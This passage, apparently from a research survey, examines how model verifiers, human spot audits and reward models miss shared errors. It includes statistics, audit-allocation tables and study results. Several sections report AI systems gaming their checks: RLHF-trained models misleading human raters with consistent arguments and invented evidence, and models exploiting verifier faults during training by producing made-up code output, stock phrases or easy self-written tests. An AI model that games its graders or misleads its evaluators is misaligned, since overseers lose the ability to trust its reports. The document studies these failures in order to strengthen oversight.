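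Nobody observes quality or shared error separately, but one can calculate how strongly the scores vary together. Let Q be the variance of true quality, C the variance of the shared error, and β₁ and β₂ the covariances of the two anchors' scores with the shared error. The covariance between two judges is K, the covariance between the judges' average and anchor k is M_k, and the covariance between the two anchors is P. The model implies

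$$K = Q + C, \qquad M_k = Q + \beta_k, \qquad P = Q + \frac{\beta_1\beta_2}{C}$$

One anchor is not enough because it gives two equations, for K and M₁, with three unknowns. If K is 1.5 and M₁ is 1.0, the anchor could be clean, with Q = 1.0 and C = 0.5. But Q = 0.8, C = 0.7 and β₁ = 0.2 fit equally well, and then the anchor is contaminated. A second anchor adds one unknown, β₂, and two equations, so there are four of each. The solution is

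$$Q = \frac{KP - M_1M_2}{K + P - M_1 - M_2}$$

and the other unknowns follow from it. If M₂ is 1.25 and P is 1.0, then Q is 1.0, so the first anchor is clean and the second is contaminated.

Other methods pick one anchor and assume that it is clean, meaning that its errors are uncorrelated with the judges' shared error. In Sunkavalli's simulations, this assumption could hide contamination in a second anchor. When the true correlations were 0.6 for the anchor assumed to be clean and 0.5 for the second anchor, the older approach estimated the second anchor's correlation as zero, while the new formula estimated it as 0.50.

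These results come from simulated data that fit the model. The model assumes that all judges respond equally strongly to quality and to the shared error, so every pair of judges should have the same covariance. Sunkavalli therefore tests this assumption before using the formula, and both real panels failed the test. One panel was three people who rated 431 stories, and the other was six language models from six providers that scored 499 answers to mathematics and science questions.

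For the six models, Sunkavalli constructed three artificial anchors with known correlations of 0, 0.4 and 0.7, then applied the formula despite the failed test. The formula estimated these correlations as 0.89, 0.96 and 1.03. The clean anchor therefore looked badly contaminated, and the last estimate is impossible because a correlation cannot exceed 1. No real panel has yet met the conditions for using the method.

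The method has other limits even where the model fits. If judges and anchors all use coarse grades, such as 1 to 5, no number of anchors is enough, in general, to determine the contamination. A prompt shared by all the judges can cause an error that makes contaminated labels look clean. If the judges and both anchors contain the same error to the same degree, the formula counts it as part of the true quality. For example, if the judges and two teams of annotators all thought 1900 was a leap year, the formula would count their agreement as evidence that they were right.

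## Do people who check a sample catch what model verifiers miss?

People learn from different sources than models do, so they may notice mistakes that every model verifier accepts. Kohli's estimate that human annotators supply about twice as many effective votes as models is consistent with this. But people can read only a small part of what models produce, so a spot audit can fail because the sample contains no wrong output. It can also fail because the auditor approves a wrong output.

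Let e be the share of accepted outputs that are wrong, and d the share of wrong outputs that the auditor notices. The probability that n random checks find nothing is

$$P(\text{none found}) = (1 - e\,d)^n$$

If 2% of accepted outputs are wrong, an auditor who notices every error in the outputs they check still has a 13% chance of finding none in 100 checks. The table gives the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

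| Accepted outputs that are wrong | Auditor notices every error | Auditor notices half | Auditor notices a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 239 |
| 2% | 149 | 299 | 598 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 1,197 | 2,396 |

The size of the whole batch hardly matters, provided it is much larger than the sample.

A small audit that finds no errors can still leave many undetected. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), two people labeled 60 answers without seeing a model judge's verdicts. The judge had accepted 16 of the answers, and they found all 16 correct. If those 16 were a simple random sample, up to 17% of the answers the judge accepts could still be wrong, at 95% confidence. If the people checking notice only half of all errors, that limit rises to about 34%.

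### Which outputs should people audit?

Developers often send people only the outputs on which verifiers disagree. This finds many errors per hour of work, but it can't reveal an error that all the verifiers share. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, shows why with a short calculation. Suppose two models extract a dollar amount from a document. Each answer is the true amount Y, plus an error c that both models make, plus an error of the model's own:

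$$Z_1 = Y + c + e_1, \qquad Z_2 = Y + c + e_2, \qquad Z_1 - Z_2 = e_1 - e_2$$

The shared error cancels, so the difference between the answers is the same whether c is zero or a million dollars.

Gun tested this on 15,600 annual reports from American companies. Gun had four open-weight models flag each report that states a numerical debt covenant, such as a limit on how much a company may borrow relative to its earnings. People then read a sample of the reports in full.

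| The four models' verdicts | Reports read | Reports that state a covenant threshold |
|---|---|---|
| All yes | 140 | 138 |
| Split | 60 | 48 |
| All no | 220 | 16 |

Gun weighted the sample, added 50 misses known from another check, and estimated that about 5% of the unanimous "no" verdicts were wrong. All four models missed about one in eight of the reports that state a threshold. A person who reviewed only the split verdicts would not have seen these reports.

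All 16 misses in the sample came from rules the four models shared. In five cases, the software that selected passages for the models left out the relevant clause. In eight, the prompt didn't ask for that kind of clause. Replacing one model with one from a different family would have corrected none of these, because the new model would have received the same text and instructions.

Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, did most of the reading in this study, and Gun personally settled the ten reports on which they disagreed. Gun points out that the models' agreement can't prove that their shared labels are correct. But the readers had the advantage of seeing whole reports without the original prompt.

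The items that models disagree on also tend to be the ones people find hardest. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, two human raters disagreed on 27% of the answers that split the two model judges, 8.4 times the rate on answers where the judges agreed. The judges shared about two-thirds of their errors. People checking only the judges' disagreements would have missed all of these shared errors and spent their time where human labels are least reliable.

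Choosing which items to recheck by the models' scores can also miss shared errors. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistics exams, rechecked a question's keyed answer only if at most one model had given it. This exposed two wrong keys. If two or more models had given the same wrong answer as the key, the study would not have rechecked the question.

### Dividing a fixed budget

A developer with a limited number of reviews has to divide them between outputs the verifiers disagreed on and outputs they all accepted. Suppose at least one of two verifiers has accepted each of 10,000 outputs. Both accepted 9,000, of which 2% are wrong, and they disagreed on the other 1,000, of which 40% are wrong. An auditor can review 300 outputs and notices every error in them.

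| Unanimous acceptances reviewed | Disagreements reviewed | Wrong outputs found | Chance of finding no shared error | Margin of error on the overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 120 | 100% | no estimate |
| 150 | 150 | 63 | 5% | ±2.2 points |
| 216 | 84 | 38 | 1% | ±2.0 points |
| 270 | 30 | 17 | 0.4% | ±2.3 points |

The approach in the first row repairs the most outputs, but it leaves all 180 shared errors uncorrected and provides no evidence that they exist.

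The last row is proportional allocation, in which each group gets reviews in proportion to its size. The third is Neyman allocation, which gives the most precise estimate of the overall error rate. It sets the number of reviews for group j in proportion to

$$N_j\sqrt{\theta_j(1-\theta_j)}$$

where N_j is the size of the group and θ_j is the share of its outputs that are correct. Nobody knows θ_j before the audit, so the developer has to guess it or run a small pilot. With any of these allocations, the developer must weight each group's error rate by the group's size. Simply pooling the 300 results would overstate the error rate whenever disagreements make up more than a tenth of the sample.

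Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared these allocations in simulated audits of GPT-5.5's multiple-choice answers, grouped by the model's stated confidence. With 200 labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 points when every group got the same number of reviews, 2.5 points with proportional allocation and 2.4 with Neyman allocation. Equal shares did badly because some groups were tiny. Choi and colleagues also warn that an audit concentrated on low-confidence answers can underrepresent a model's confident errors.

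For shared errors, a simpler rule may be enough. The developer decides what rate of shared error would be unacceptable, then reserves enough reviews of randomly chosen unanimous acceptances to be likely to find one at that rate. The remaining reviews can go to disagreements. For a 2% rate, the developer would reserve 149 of the 300 reviews, which nearly matches the second row of the table.

### What share of errors do people notice?

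The most important measure is the share of wrong outputs accepted by a model verifier that people then reject, but very few studies report it. Most audits treat the human verdict as the truth, so if the person also misses a mistake, the audit counts it as a correct acceptance. In *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, reviewers examined 90 passes and 90 failures recorded by an automated verifier and agreed with 169 of the 180 decisions. This result measures how often reviewers disagreed with the verifier, but not how many errors they overlooked.

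Gun cites a small comparison that comes closer to answering this question. Two experts and two language models each judged whether 100 passages of source text kept the meaning of the model-written quotations they replaced. The two models agreed on 86, and on six of those both experts chose a different label from the models. People can therefore disagree with verdicts that models share. But the experts also disagreed with each other on 17 of the 100, so their joint verdict is not a perfect standard either.

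*EduPanel* (2026) measured detection directly by planting errors in an AI judge's outputs on teaching videos and having human experts check them. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct outputs. Even when they noticed a problem, they often left their own rating unchanged.

When errors are rare, an auditor with these two rates would object to more correct outputs than wrong ones. If 20 of 1,000 accepted outputs were wrong, the auditor would object to about 9 of those and 98 correct ones. Someone then has to recheck the objections, as Gun had to after comparing one of the model readers with 12 other models. On 11 documents, the reader disagreed with a verdict that all 12 shared. Gun read those documents and found that the 12 models were wrong on two, the reader was wrong on seven, and two were unclear.

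A developer can estimate what share of errors an auditor catches by mixing known wrong outputs into the auditor's queue, preferably ones the model verifier has accepted. With 50 such outputs and a detection rate near 50%, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points. If an auditor who catches half of all errors finds errors in 1% of a random sample, the true error rate is probably closer to 2%.

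### Maintainers and answer keys

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran the most realistic study of people reviewing work that had passed an automated check (METR, 2026). It asked four maintainers of open-source projects to review 296 AI-written patches from SWE-bench Verified, most of which had passed the benchmark's tests, and 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

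The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, so their standards were strict or inconsistent. METR used that figure as a baseline and concluded that maintainers would still reject roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. From the test results, METR estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest model in the study, would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. The estimate fell to about 8 minutes when METR used the maintainers' decisions instead.

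The maintainers rejected some patches for failing to solve the problem or breaking other code, and others for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, so a rejection doesn't always mean they found a fault. Nobody independently established which patches were wrong, so the study can't show what share of the faults the maintainers caught. The automated check was also a set of tests rather than a model. The results do show that experienced reviewers raise many objections to code that passes the tests.

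Experts who review benchmarks can find errors that earlier checks missed. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) closely reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and found that 16 had incorrect or physically impossible reference answers. *HLE-Verified* (2026) lists other kinds of defects in the same exam, including questions that give too little information and solutions that contradict their own final answers.

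A first human review can also miss a lot. Experts had screened every problem in SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI's audit later found faults in the benchmark, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels it "Flawed".

### Convincing mistakes

People are more likely to miss an error if the output is persuasive. The best-known evidence is from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually by using an automatic score that predicts their ratings. The researchers had people judge a small model's outputs from before and after this training, without telling them which was which.

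| Task | Time limit | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a long text, score based on judgments of similar answers | 3 minutes | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions about a long text, score based on general preferences | 3 minutes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming problems | 10 minutes | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely improved the share of correct outputs. The people judging them didn't put in less effort. On the programming problems, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, against 540 before training) and wrote slightly more tests.

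Wen and colleagues examined how people came to accept the wrong outputs. Before training, the model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other, and readers noticed. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its wrong programs were also harder to read, so people relied on a few tests of their own, and some wrong programs passed them all. The researchers warn that developers who check a few examples could be misled in the same way.

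Those models were small and are now old, and the time limits were short. More time would presumably help people with a text too long to finish in three minutes, but it wouldn't supply knowledge they lack. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), paid reviewers with a median of five years' Python experience took about 50 minutes per program and could run the code and consult manuals. They still caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than model critics did. The researchers attribute this mostly to the reviewers' shorter comments, but also to gaps in their knowledge of particular libraries and the difficulty of the bugs.

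### Expertise, attention and rare errors

Expertise matters partly because experts care about the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output, in nine studies but not in four others. Those four all used domain experts on tasks like those in their own work. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Among the nine, the bias was much weaker when experts worked on familiar tasks.

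People who check samples can also miss errors because their attention lapses. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to think about. An auditor who has just approved 60 correct outputs may not be reading closely when the first wrong one arrives. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the example of model-written clinical summaries, 1.47% of which (about one in 68) contained invented information. Someone reading the summaries one at a time could miss errors this rare, but a hospital that produces thousands of summaries would end up with many of them. The same paper describes invented court cases that neither the lawyer who filed them nor the trial court that relied on them caught.

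Direct measurements of fatigue in this kind of work are scarce. METR found no sign that maintainers became stricter or more lenient as they saw more attempts at the same problem. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) used eye tracking with 32 participants to compare how engineers read code labeled as model-written with how they read unlabeled code. But a reader can look at a faulty line for longer and still miss the fault.

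### Deferring to a displayed verdict

An auditor who sees that a model has approved an output may trust that approval too much, a tendency called automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Omission is the greater danger in a spot audit, since a model has already approved every output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

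*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people defer to a model they know is usually right. Each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions on law, medicine and an artificial language, first alone and then after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants were right 55% of the time alone and 71% after the conversation, but always accepting the chatbot's answer would have scored 75%.

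The chatbot gave 192 wrong answers, one per participant. Participants ended up with the right answer in only 72 of these cases (38%), below the 50% expected from a coin toss. In 20 of those 72 cases, the chatbot had argued for the right answer during the conversation.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they were more often right when the chatbot was wrong. In a second experiment, participants could check a model's answers online. Afterward, they were more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. People doing their own research may look mainly for confirmation, which is a reason not to count every search as an independent check.

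Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model did better than either the model or people alone. They concluded that the participants probably succeeded partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. Using such knowledge is the most plausible way for a person to catch an error that several models share, but this becomes less common as models learn more.

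The simplest precaution is to hide the automated verdict from both human reviewers and model judges. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026) gave two people 40 passed and 20 failed test cases from an AI application without showing them the automated results. METR, however, told its maintainers that the patches had passed an automated grader, because the maintainers could not run the usual tests themselves. This may have made them more lenient, so the true rejection rate could be even higher.

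### Does AI assistance bring the shared error back?

Auditors who work without AI help read slowly and may lack the knowledge to find an error, while those who use a model may adopt its mistakes. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind study, compared different forms of help for people deciding whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. A model with a search engine had already judged all 1,918 sentences and was right on 87.7%.

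On the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the researchers varied how much of its work the raters saw:

| What the raters saw | Raters' accuracy when the model was right | Raters' accuracy when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

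Showing raters the model's full reasoning and verdicts therefore reintroduced its mistakes. Showing only the evidence helped when the model was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. The evidence was quoted word for word from web pages, so raters could draw their own conclusions. But a model still chose the passages, and if it had left out the decisive one, raters would have had no reason to look for it.

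In a later round, the raters had more practice and their unassisted accuracy on all sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the model's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than they were working alone.

The best arrangement in the study accepted the model's verdict when the model was confident and otherwise used the majority verdict of raters who had seen the evidence. It was 91.3% accurate, against 87.7% for the model alone. The published figures imply that the model misjudged about 236 sentences. About 125 of these were in the confident group, which nobody reviewed, and they made up about three-quarters of the errors that remained. Confidence was measured as the share of the model's repeated attempts that agreed, so this arrangement is weakest on errors the model makes consistently.

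McAleese and colleagues gave reviewers more active help from a model, CriticGPT, which writes comments on possible bugs that reviewers can keep, edit or delete. Reviewers who started from its comments wrote more comprehensive critiques than reviewers working alone. These critiques were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own, but they included fewer invented problems. Reviewers deleted suggestions more often than they added their own, so they mainly filtered what the model had found.

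The study also tested CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that one reviewer had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second reviewer read the answer and the critique, and in 24% of cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second reviewers gave "flawless" answers a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time. The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% comes only from answers it had flagged, and some reviewers may have deferred to it. Even so, people had overlooked real problems that a model could find.

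More recent work uses models to reduce how much experts have to read. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) considers research problems where correct solutions are rare and experts read everything a model verifier accepts. The number of expert reviews per correct solution found is then one divided by the verifier's precision. If 5% of solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts 95% of correct solutions and 40% of wrong ones, experts do nine reviews for each correct solution they find. Halving the false acceptance rate reduces this to five.

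Their method first proposes specific errors, then checks whether each one is real and serious. The same model was much better at checking a named error than at judging a whole solution, with its AUROC rising from 0.68 to 0.90 on research-level mathematics. Compared with repeated voting, the method cut the number of wrong solutions that experts had to read by 46% on average, at the same low rate of false rejection. In all 11 OpenAI preprints it examined, it also found mistakes that OpenAI's internal models had overlooked.

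When a model names an error, an expert's work should be easier too, because they know where to look. But this doesn't help them find errors the model missed, and an expert who checks only the named errors won't catch those. *EduPanel* found a difference in this direction, with experts catching 51% of the false positives planted in the judge's output and 40% of the false negatives.

Checks counted as human are sometimes partly done by a model, or are incomplete. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), scientists assessed AI-written reviews of published papers. One reported using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to check a claim about a paper's code. Claude 4.5 was among the AI reviewers in the study, so a check like this could amount to one Claude model confirming another. Another scientist thought an AI reviewer's claim about some code seemed correct, but had not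 read all of the code.

A model can also influence which human verdicts are reviewed. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a person's label became final if a language model agreed with it, and otherwise went to an adjudicator. So the adjudicator never saw mistakes that the person and the model both made. The paper notes that a model used this way may share the failures of the model judges under study.

An auditor can use a model and still reach an independent verdict by judging each output before reading the model's critique. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which people relied less on an AI recommendation if they had to commit to an answer before seeing it. The auditor would record a first verdict, then read the critique and record a second. The first verdicts give an estimate of the error rate without the model's influence. Checking the changed verdicts against a source or with another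 expert would show how often the model corrected the auditor and how often it led the auditor to drop a valid objection.

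## Do the checks hold up when a model is trained or selected to pass them?

Researchers usually test a verifier on outputs that were not selected for passing it. Developers then use the verifier to pick one of many attempts or to reward a model in training. Both uses favor any output the verifier accepts, including wrong ones, so the measured false acceptance rate can make the results look safer than they are.

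Suppose a verifier accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. The table shows what it accepts from 10,000 answers by generators of different quality.

| Generator is right | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 4,750 | 500 | 10% |
| 10% of the time | 950 | 900 | 49% |
| 1% of the time | 95 | 990 | 91% |

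The verifier is equally good in every row, but there are fewer and fewer right answers for it to accept.

### Retrying until an answer passes

Suppose the generator tries up to N times and stops at the first answer the verifier accepts. As before, s is the generator's accuracy, and a and b are the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Each attempt passes with probability r = sa + (1−s)b. The probability of ending with a right answer, a special case of a formula by Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, is

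$$P_N = \frac{s\,a}{r}\left(1-(1-r)^N\right)$$

For the generator that is right 10% of the time, the chance of returning a right answer is 9.5% after one attempt and 33% after five. It never exceeds 51%, because more attempts make it more likely that an answer passes but don't change the share of passing answers that are right.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) used the ordinary tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the verifier, and much larger test suites to decide which programs were correct. Among programs that passed the ordinary tests, those written by weaker models were more often wrong. Even with unlimited retries, some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

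More attempts can even do harm, because tasks differ in difficulty. When the researchers set the penalty for accepting a wrong program at four times the reward for accepting a correct one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even with no penalty for computation. Suppose the verifier in the table judges a generator that is right 90% of the time on half of the tasks and 1% of the time on the rest. After one attempt, it has accepted right answers on 43% of tasks and wrong ones on 5%. With unlimited retries, those shares rise to 54% and 46%. The easy tasks pass early, so most of the later acceptances are wrong answers to hard tasks.

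This example assumes that every wrong answer has the same chance of passing. If the generator writes a wrong answer that always passes, like the faulty leap-year function, the search stops there, and allowing more retries makes no difference.

Adding judges doesn't reliably help either. Iyengar analyzed eight language models' verdicts on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition math problems. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight models. A single verdict from a randomly chosen judge accepted 50.7% of wrong answers and 93.1% of right ones, while a majority of nine such verdicts accepted 53.4% and 95.5%. The ratio of wrong to right acceptances rose slightly, and the share of problems solved hardly changed. But on the science questions in GPQA, using nine verdicts cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and, with 64 attempts per question, raised the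 share of questions solved by 4.8 percentage points.

Best-of-N sampling submits the highest-scoring of N answers. When N is large, its accuracy depends on how many of the very highest-scoring answers are right, which an average error rate doesn't show. In Iyengar's data, selecting by a score that combined many weak verifiers gave a right answer on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, but on only about 43% of GPQA problems. Selecting by a single judge verdict did better on GPQA, at 46% to 49%.

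A check's measured rate of accepting wrong outputs also becomes outdated when the generator improves. HumanEval's original tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open-weight model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. GPT-4o's accepted programs are still more reliable overall because it writes far fewer wrong ones. The same problem affects reward models, but because they score outputs on a scale, Iyengar could remove it by setting a separate pass mark for each generator, which isn't possible with a fixed test suite.

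### Random noise and persistent errors in training

In reinforcement learning, selection also changes the generator. A common method reinforces attempts that score above the average for their question. If the verifier's errors are random and independent across attempts, right answers receive an average reward of a and wrong answers receive an average reward of b. The useful signal is the difference a − b, which is Youden's J.

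*Rate or Fate?* (2026), a theoretical and experimental study of such noise, finds that a positive J mostly means slower learning. If J is zero or negative, more training brings no progress or makes the model worse. At the same J, false acceptances often did more damage than false rejections. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72% on MATH-500 after training with rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, and 76% after training without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when rewards were reversed for 30% of the questions.

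Persistent errors are different because the model can learn to trigger them. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained two small models on sums of decimal numbers, where a program can always compute the right answer. They then added specific faults to the verifier:

| Fault in the verifier | Effect on training |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
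| Rejects right answers in a certain format | Slower learning, similar final accuracy |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Accuracy stops improving too early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Accuracy falls to almost zero |

The two words had different effects because they came with different habits. A model that began with "Certainly" still did the arithmetic, while a model rewarded for "python" wrote code it could not run and made up the output. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depended on how often the model already showed such a habit and whether the habit occurred with right or wrong answers.

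The verifier's initial false acceptance rate poorly predicted how well training went. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer accepted fewer wrong answers at the start than one that accepted them on both sides. Training with the one-sided verifier still went worse, apparently because its reward pushed the model's answers consistently too high or too low.

Language-model judges have faults of this kind even when no one adds them. Gupta and Joshi report a training run in which 94% of a model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge tended to accept answers that opened that way. In another experiment, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers that the judge accepted.

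### Training on a leaky test suite

The faults in a widely used test suite were less harmful, at least for small models. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) describes a July 2026 experiment that trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks, using tests as the reward. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per task, and the other used a hardened suite of about 105 per task. The groups were otherwise the same, each with five runs of 400 training steps. Zhang preregistered the main analyses before collecting the data.

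The runs with the original tests earned 8.4 percentage points more reward than the hardened runs. But the hardened group was ahead by only 0.2 points on 292 tasks that neither group had trained on, scored with the larger test suites. The upper confidence limit on that lead was 0.75 points, within the 1.5 points that Zhang had set in advance as the largest acceptable loss. The extra reward therefore came from easier tests, not greater ability, but training on those tests did little measurable harm.

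Zhang also read all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the hardened ones. About 48% were actually wrong (uncertainty range 36% to 61%). Most of the others failed for reasons such as mistakes in the hardened tests, invalid inputs or time limits. Counting all 2,821 as false acceptances would have roughly doubled the estimate of false acceptances.

The models were rewarded for some wrong programs during training but did not learn to favor them. Programs that failed the hardened tests made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. The models already made the same characteristic mistakes before training. The share also did not grow in two other small models, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, even in runs of 800 steps, although a modest rise could have gone undetected in the Llama runs.

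This is partly because a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one, so when a group of attempts contains both, the reward doesn't favor the wrong program. The danger is in groups where every passing program fails the hardened tests. These made up 12% to 14% of the groups with any passing program.

The results probably differ from those of the "python" experiment because no single trick works as widely. Writing Python earned a reward on every sum, whereas a gap in one MBPP task's tests usually lets a mistake earn a reward only in that task. There might be more general tricks with a larger model or longer tasks, and Zhang limits the conclusions to small models and short programs.

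Before training, Zhang sampled only 16 programs per task from the model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the hardened ones. These counts predicted which tasks would reward such programs during training (a rank correlation of 0.80). The counts also correlated at 0.69 to 0.75 between the three model families, so a gap in the tests often rewards similar mistakes in models from different developers. Repairing the 18 worst test suites would remove about half of these rewards.

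### Ensembles of reward models

An older defense is to combine the scores of several reward models, which developers train on human preferences. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes three ways to do this: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a penalty from the average when the scores vary. Suppose three reward models give a good answer 6, 6 and 6, and a padded answer 10, 8 and 1. The padded answer has the higher average (6.3 against 6), but the good answer has the higher minimum (6 against 1). If all three models give the padded answer 9, it scores higher than the good answer under every method.

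*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) tested how different the reward models need to be. The researchers pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each into five reward models, again varying the seed. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary data. But when one of them selected the best of many answers, reward models from the same pretraining run also overrated that answer, while those from other runs scored it significantly lower. Despite the different fine-tuning seeds, reward models from the same run still shared much of what they had learned in pretraining, including errors that selection could exploit.

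Ensembles of reward models with different pretraining runs worked better than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than single reward models. But members of the better ensembles still shared some mistakes. Models trained against them wrote summaries that were too short when the reward was for factual accuracy and too long when it was for general quality, and chat assistants overused stock answer formats. The five pretraining runs used the same architecture and training text, and the reward models for each task learned from the same labeled data.

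*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that if the reward models' errors are independent and average to zero, the loss from optimizing their combined score shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of models. Halving the loss therefore takes four times as many models. Errors that the models share remain no matter how many are added.

Newer results suggest that using judges from different model families makes exploits harder to transfer but doesn't rule them out. Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which answers consisting of a single symbol or a stock opening fooled judges from several developers. Average false acceptance rates were 81% for Llama-3-70B, 67% for Qwen2.5-72B, 15% for GPT-4o and 6% for OpenAI's o1. A panel that required o1's approval would have rejected most of these answers, while a panel of only the Llama and Qwen models could have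 accepted many. These tests used fixed answers, and the survey found that the methods proposed for combining correlated judges had not yet been tried as rewards in training.

### Anchoring a model that writes its own tests

If one model learns to write both programs and tests, it can earn rewards by making the tests easy. *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests* (Nunez and Najafirad, September 2026) describes CoVer, a method that ties both roles to an outside standard, the ground-truth tests that come with each training task and that the model did not write. A program's reward is the share of those tests it passes.

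The model also writes its own tests, and CoVer runs each of them on 16 of the model's programs. Let E be the test's pass-or-fail results. The test's reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} I(E;\,y) & \text{if } \text{Cov}(E, y) > 0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much the results reveal about the programs' quality. The condition on the covariance excludes tests that favor worse programs. In one example, 8 of 16 programs were correct. A test that all 8 correct programs and one wrong program passed earned 0.685, while an equally valid test that all 16 passed earned zero. Before calculating rewards, CoVer also removes tests that give the same results on all 16 programs as another test.

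The table shows average accuracy on five programming benchmarks, starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Version | Programs correct at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| Before training | 30.2% |
| Learns to write programs only | 33.5% |
| Tests earn rewards when programs pass them | 33.9% |
| Tests earn rewards for separating fully correct programs from the rest | 34.8% |
| Full CoVer | 35.9% |

CoVer improved on the original model by 5.8 points and on the version with the simpler test reward by 2.0. Two independent runs of CoVer differed by 0.6 points. Training still relied on ground-truth tests, which determined the programs' reward even in the version with the simpler test reward. Nunez and Najafirad leave training without such tests to future work and warn that the two roles could then make matching mistakes.

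Training with another self-generated reward, agreement with the model's own majority answer, can strengthen a wrong consensus. In one run cited by Gupta and Joshi, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another experiment, obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse if the researchers targeted specific problems, but not if they chose them at random.

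Even with anchoring, the generated tests miss some faults. Of the programs that passed all 16 of CoVer's tests for a new problem, 86.8% were correct by the ground-truth tests. One wrong program was supposed to copy a list but gave the same list a second name, so changing one "copy" changed both. The fault appeared only if a test copied a list, changed one version and then read the other. None of the 16 tests did all three, while 4 of the 8 ground-truth tests caught the fault.

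### Fresh checks and rotating verifiers

A held-out check plays no part in training or selection, so nothing has pushed the model toward answers it wrongly accepts. The check needs both new tasks and a different way of judging them. Stroebl and colleagues note that the wrong programs they found would have gone undetected if the original HumanEval tests had served as both the verifier and the final measure. Zhang likewise recommends measuring ability on tasks outside the training set, because the reward on training tasks reflects only what the tests check.

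Repeatedly using a held-out check to select models makes its scores less reliable. Suppose a developer scores 20 versions of a model on 200 tasks and keeps the best. If every version has a true accuracy of 70% and the scores vary independently, the winner will score about 76% on average. On 200 new tasks, it would average about 70%. The developer can reuse the old tasks to choose between versions but needs new ones to measure the winner's accuracy.

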